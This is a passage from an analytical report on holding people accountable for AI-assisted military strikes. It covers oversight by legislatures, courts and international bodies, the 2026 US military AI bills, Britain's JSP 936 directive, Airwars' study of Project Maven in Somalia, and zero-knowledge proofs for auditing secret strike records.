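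The later version suits AI-assisted targeting better because the family would not have to prove that software proposed their house. They would need to show that the state's bomb killed their relatives, which a strike log and bomb fragments might establish. The commander's state of mind would be irrelevant. Paying for each mistake would also give the state a reason to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold.

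A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting quickly. It would also have a reason to deny having carried out strikes, and some claimants might invent losses. Money also cannot replace punishment when someone has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that personal accountability deters future crimes and shows victims that society condemns what happened to them. War torts would therefore have to operate alongside criminal law. States have not created such a system, although the United States sometimes makes voluntary payments to civilians without admitting legal liability.

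### From the captain back to the order

To judge how much blame belongs to the captain, an investigator can ask what other competent reviewers would have done in the same position, which accident investigators call the substitution test. The captain's decision to skip recent images deserves closer attention if most reviewers in the cell opened them within their 36 seconds. If nearly all of them skipped the images too, disciplining the captain would do little to protect other families.

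The quota itself made careful review impossible. If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can do 12 an hour, so 100 an hour would require at least nine reviewers. The order also counted approvals instead of reviews, so a captain who spent time rejecting a bad nomination would fall further behind.

On these facts, the captain might deserve discipline, but most of the blame belongs to the commander, who knew the error rate, lowered the threshold and set the quota. The fielding official is also partly to blame for not warning the reviewers. The investigator should find out whether anyone senior to the commander approved the quota or had seen the test results. The quota and the threshold need a policy-level review, because they applied to all the other targets the cell approved that day.

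## Oversight by legislatures, courts and outside investigators

In the invented case, the investigator who traced the captain's mistake back to the commander's order works for the same armed force they do. Senior officers can accept the findings, reject them or, as with the Minab report, withhold them. Outsiders can check the investigation only if they can get the evidence, and few have the power to demand it.

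| Overseer | Evidence available | Powers | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and reports | Subpoenas and budget cuts | Slow enforcement, or a majority that will not press |
| Pentagon inspector general | In principle, all the department's records | Access inside the department, subpoenas outside it | The defence secretary can stop some inquiries |
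| Domestic courts | Whatever survives claims of secrecy | Orders to disclose evidence and pay damages | Dismissal before anyone produces evidence |
| International Criminal Court | Witnesses, public sources and what states provide | Arrest warrants that member states must carry out | No jurisdiction over many conflicts |
| International Court of Justice | What the states in the case submit | Binding rulings between states | Both states must have consented |
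| UN missions | Interviews, imagery, public sources | None | Governments refuse to cooperate |
| Civilian groups | Public evidence and released documents | Lawsuits for documents | Secrecy and areas that nobody can reach |

### Congress and the inspector general

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance, though their staff need one. Committees can subpoena a decision record, but enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is slow. A criminal referral goes to the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and a civil suit can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. Congress can often apply pressure faster through funding, which is why senators tried to tie Hegseth's travel budget to disclosure of the details of the Minab strike.

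Hearings can at least put expert criticism on the public record. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Since 2018 the Pentagon has also had to send Congress an annual list of operations that it confirmed or reasonably suspected had harmed civilians. The list relies on the military's own assessments. The report for 2021 accepted responsibility for 12 deaths, all in Afghanistan, and listed no incidents in Syria. Airwars (2022) called the omission a serious concern, because it had documented at least 17 incidents of harm from US actions, with 15 civilian deaths. The law does not require the Pentagon to state whether software proposed a target.

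The inspector general has better access, because federal law gives the office a right to the department's records. But the defence secretary can stop an audit or investigation that involves operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if this is necessary to protect national security. The secretary must then tell Congress why. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

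### Why courts rarely reach the facts

A family that sues the United States over a mistaken strike first has to overcome the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for negligence but excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country.

American courts also decline to decide what they call political questions, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and its owner sued, denying any link to chemical weapons or terrorism. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because deciding it would have meant judging whether the attack was justified. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen that killed a preacher who opposed al-Qaeda. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but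 wrote separately that congressional oversight was a joke and asked who would check the executive if judges did not.

A case that survives these rules may still fail because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by three widows over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment, but an appeals court declined to reopen the case.

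One lawsuit came close to examining how the United States selects people as targets. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, claimed that he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016 and must be on a list of people to kill. A judge let part of the suit go ahead in 2018 because a US citizen has a right to due process, but dismissed it a year later after the government invoked state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case on another ground. Several forces were bombing Syria, and Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States had fired at him, although he was asking for the records that could have shown this.

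In 2007 Dutch aircraft bombed a walled farmhouse near Chora, in Afghanistan, and killed members of the family living there. In 2022 a Dutch court in The Hague found the attack unlawful because the state had not produced enough evidence that the house was a military target. If other courts followed this approach, a force without a complete record of its targeting decision would risk losing in court, even if it had chosen the target carefully.

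In 2006, in a case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that when the army attacks a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, a thorough and independent investigation must follow, covering how the army identified the target and the circumstances of the attack. The ruling made review of individual targeting decisions a legal requirement in such cases. The court had in mind an army that selected these people one at a time. There is no public evidence that Israel has investigated every comparable strike in Gaza since 2023.

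### International courts and UN missions

The International Criminal Court generally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the court could take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto. The court has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined in 2015, but evidence about individual strikes there has been scarce. When the judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, mainly over the denial of food and other essentials, they said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two intentional attacks against civilians. The court's statute also lets states object to disclosing information that would harm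 their national security.

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled on the facts, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Iran based part of that case on a 1955 friendship treaty that allowed either country to bring disputes to the court. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty, so Iran can no longer use it to bring a case over Minab.

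UN missions do not need a state's consent to begin work, but they cannot make anyone testify or hand over files. They usually apply a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is less than a criminal conviction requires. As the mission on Iran showed, they can often establish what a bomb hit but have much weaker evidence of what the person who approved the strike knew.

### What the 2026 proposals in Congress would require

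Several senators proposed rules for military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security's comparison of the bills identifies a few clauses that would help a reviewer examine an individual decision.

Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require the Pentagon to retain records on targeting decisions. This is the most direct of the proposals, but its effect depends largely on what counts as a record. In the warehouse case, the Pentagon might satisfy the clause by keeping only the one-line entry with the label, score and approval time, which omits the dismissed warning. The bill would also write a civilian harm office into law, but give it no specific role in reviewing AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal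 force to the annual defence bill in June.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require documentation and audit mechanisms for "high-consequence" uses of AI. An audit can reveal more than stored records alone because someone has to examine them. The bill's effect would depend on how the Pentagon classified its tools. A program that recommends targets would presumably qualify, but officials might argue that one that translates messages or summarises files does not, even if its errors carry through to a target nomination. The bill would also require a person to give uncertain or anomalous outputs additional review, which could help before a strike if the software can identify those outputs. The Pentagon could delay telling Congress about certain high-consequence capabilities when immediate disclosure could endanger national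 security.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a designated commander to be accountable under military and international law for "each engagement or class of engagements". The words "or class of engagements" could change the clause's effect considerably. A reviewer can ask an officer who is accountable for one strike on a house what they knew about that house, but an officer accountable for every strike on vehicles in a province for a month, though still identifiable, may have known nothing about the vehicle in question. The bill would also require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions, and operators to assess outputs for compliance with the law. Both requirements would help a reviewer work out which person or system chose a target.

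#### The defence bills

The annual National Defense Authorization Act was the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. Section 1647 of the Senate committee's version would create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The repository is meant to find faults in systems, so the Minab strike might never appear in it if an official recorded the reportedly bypassed warnings as a human failure. Just Security notes that few of the proposals specifically require anyone to report civilian harm or over-reliance on software.

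Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise or stop a system's use of force and to understand the context in which it operates. Section 1653 calls for a clear human chain of command. As described, neither section requires anyone to examine individual strikes afterwards.

Section 1524 of the House version would instead order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to include requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability. It would also extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would include software such as Maven. But the Pentagon would write the requirements itself, and the clause does not list what an audit must be able to reconstruct. Good documentation of a model's development might be enough to satisfy the requirements, as with the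 Pentagon's 2020 "traceable" principle.

None of the proposals specifies which data the military must keep for a decision, covers reviews or investigations after AI has contributed to civilian harm, or sets limits on tempo. They also barely cover software used early in the targeting cycle, before a person makes the final choice. A short amendment could fill the largest gap by listing the fields a decision record must contain and requiring an independent review whenever credible evidence links an AI-assisted strike to civilian deaths.

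The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the version it had reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. Its announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived the negotiations. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the two chambers still had matters to settle. Whatever the negotiators kept from Sections 1647 and 1524 has no legal force until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. The previous year's act is already law and, according to the research institute LawAI, includes a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, both of which operate at the policy level.

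### The British approach

Britain already has rules that cover decision-support software. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, whether the software recommends a target or schedules repairs. Each main part of the organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams must assess ethical risks and document their work throughout a system's life, and senior officials or ministers must approve the riskiest projects.

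This is broader than the current American directive and makes it easier to find out who accepted a system's known weaknesses. In the invented case, a British investigator would look for the risk assessment that dealt with the 30 percent error rate. The named officer answers for how the organisation manages AI, however, whereas Schiff's commander would answer for an engagement. JSP 936 is also an internal directive that the ministry can rewrite without a vote in Parliament, and it gives outsiders no right to see the record of a strike.

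Since 2013, British courts have been able to hear secret evidence in closed session in civil cases, an option American courts lack in comparable cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party but generally cannot discuss the secret material with them. The judge can therefore rule on evidence that an American court might exclude altogether, but a family that sues might lose without learning why.

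### What Airwars learned from effects in Somalia

Outsiders without access to records can still count strikes and deaths, as Airwars did for the early use of Maven in Somalia. Its study, published in November 2026 as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and in The Intercept, compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. It relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that the military brought Maven's computer vision to a Somali airbase that month.

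The number of strikes comes from Airwars' database, which draws on official statements, local news, photographs, social media and military documents that journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests, according to The Intercept (2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
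|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The third row follows from the first two. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster. The increase in deaths per strike is weaker evidence of a change, because one very deadly strike can move the average. The share of strikes causing harm rose from about 14 percent to just over 20 percent, but this could also be chance, since the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 11 percentage points.

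Even a clear rise would not show that Maven caused it. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as an area of active hostilities, and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes some strikes under the looser rules, and simply comparing the periods before and after Maven cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The study acknowledges the other causes and states that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

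The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that some deaths never reach the news because al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, forces the phone company to suspend service in some rural areas. Counts can also be too high. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a criticism of Airwars entries from 2024 that inferred an American role from Somali references to "international partners". Other countries also carry out strikes in Somalia, so this inference may attribute their strikes to the United States. The criticism concerns later years than the Maven comparison, but similar attribution errors could affect such a study.

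The findings still help test the claim by Maven's advocates that it protects civilians. If the software had greatly reduced harm per strike, the findings should have shown it unless the other changes cancelled it out. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, but gave no figures that contradict the count. The study includes no response from the Pentagon.

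The Pentagon could reduce the uncertainty by publishing whether Maven contributed to each of the 153 later strikes. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules. They would still need to know whether commanders used Maven mainly for harder targets.

#### One attack, seven years later

The study also describes a single decision made during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim, and Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

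The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book. Without that disclosure, outside investigators who interviewed Barakat and studied the wreckage might have had no reason to ask about software. Knowing that Maven detected the vehicle does not establish how Maven labelled it or what the commander saw before attacking.

Repeating the Somalia study for current strikes would be harder. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) counts at least 207 strikes between Trump's return to office and July 2026, compared with 48 under Biden. It warns that its total may be too low because official statements are incomplete. Reporters can recover some of the missing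 information. *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* (The Nation) describes strikes that the command acknowledged only after a journalist asked about them.

### Overseeing records that must stay secret

A government can let outsiders check a secret record without publishing it, most simply by giving a few independent people clearance to read everything. Australia did this when it asked a judge, Paul Brereton, to examine the conduct of its special forces in Afghanistan. His inquiry could compel soldiers to answer questions, and it interviewed more than 400 witnesses. In 2020 it reported credible information about 39 unlawful killings. The government published a redacted version and set up an office to investigate the crimes.

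Security clearance is of little use to investigators if the government can choose which files to hand over. In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, examined the case and found that Khan had posed a serious threat. But ministers withheld key documents, so the committee could not assess how they had decided to kill him. A reviewer of AI-assisted strikes would need a legal right to see the whole decision record and the power to choose which strikes to investigate.

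Delayed release works for information that loses its military value over time. A law could require the Pentagon to publish the age of the evidence and the number of dismissed warnings after 90 days, and most of the target file after two years. It could keep the names of junior staff secret. The dates should be fixed in advance so that officials can't keep extending the delay, as Hegseth's advisers reportedly did when they put off the Minab report until after an election.

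Redacted summaries can come out sooner, but readers have to trust whoever decides what to leave out. A 1980 US law lets prosecutors in criminal cases replace classified evidence with a summary only if a judge who has read the original finds that the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. A cleared reviewer could provide a similar safeguard for a strike report by certifying that the summary includes every fact that weakens its conclusion. For Baghuz, such a reviewer would have had to ask why the public summary did not discuss the disputed strike log.

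### Proving that a force followed a rule

Outsiders can use cryptography to check whether some rules were followed without reading the record. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true but reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

A map-colouring puzzle shows how this is possible. Suppose someone claims to have coloured a network of dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and covers every dot. The verifier chooses one line and uncovers the dots at its ends. They should be different colours, but because of the shuffle, the verifier learns nothing about the rest of the solution. The prover then shuffles again and they repeat the test. If the network has *m* lines and the prover is cheating, each round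 has at least a 1 in *m* chance of exposing a bad line. The chance of escaping *k* rounds is at most:

(1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ

With 1,000 lines and 10,000 rounds, the chance that a false claim passes is less than 1 in 20,000. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that this method can prove any claim whose supporting evidence a computer can check efficiently, because software can translate the claim into a colouring puzzle. Modern systems replace the rounds with one short file that anyone can verify.

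For a targeting decision, the force would first publish a sealed code for the record *w*, adding a long random number *r* so that nobody could guess a short record and test the guess:

*c* = H(*w*, *r*)

The force would then prove that it knows a *w* and an *r* that produce *c*, and that *w* satisfies a rule, for example that someone had observed the building within the past 180 days or that a second officer had cleared every warning. An outside body would learn that the record passed, but not the target's location, the source of the image or the officer's name. If a force had to provide such a proof within a week of each strike, the outside body could start by investigating strikes that lacked one.

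*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle et al., 2018) describes a prototype of a similar tool for overseeing secret, court-ordered surveillance. Judges and agencies post cryptographic commitments (codes that fix a record's contents without revealing them) for their orders and actions, prove that they followed required steps, and jointly calculate public statistics without revealing individual cases.

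A proof can also show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. This takes more computing because the proof has to cover billions of calculations. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reported generating such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow before an urgent strike but fast enough for a review the next day. No armed force appears to have used zero-knowledge proofs to account for its strikes.

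A valid proof shows that the stored data met the rule but, like a hash, cannot show that the data is true. The rule may also test the wrong thing. The Minab school's file had been revalidated repeatedly, so it might have passed a rule that required a recent review. It would have failed a rule that required a recent observation of the building's use, if the program could distinguish review dates from observation dates.

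Some legal duties cannot be written into software. A program can check whether an officer entered estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, but not whether the harm was excessive or whether the officer did everything feasible to verify the target.

A proof also cannot cover a strike that the force never logged, but outside evidence could help reveal the omission. If Airwars had the time and place of an alleged strike in Somalia, Africa Command could be required to prove either that a sealed record matched it or that none did. If none did, and investigators then found fragments of an American bomb at the site, the fragments would be evidence of a missing record.
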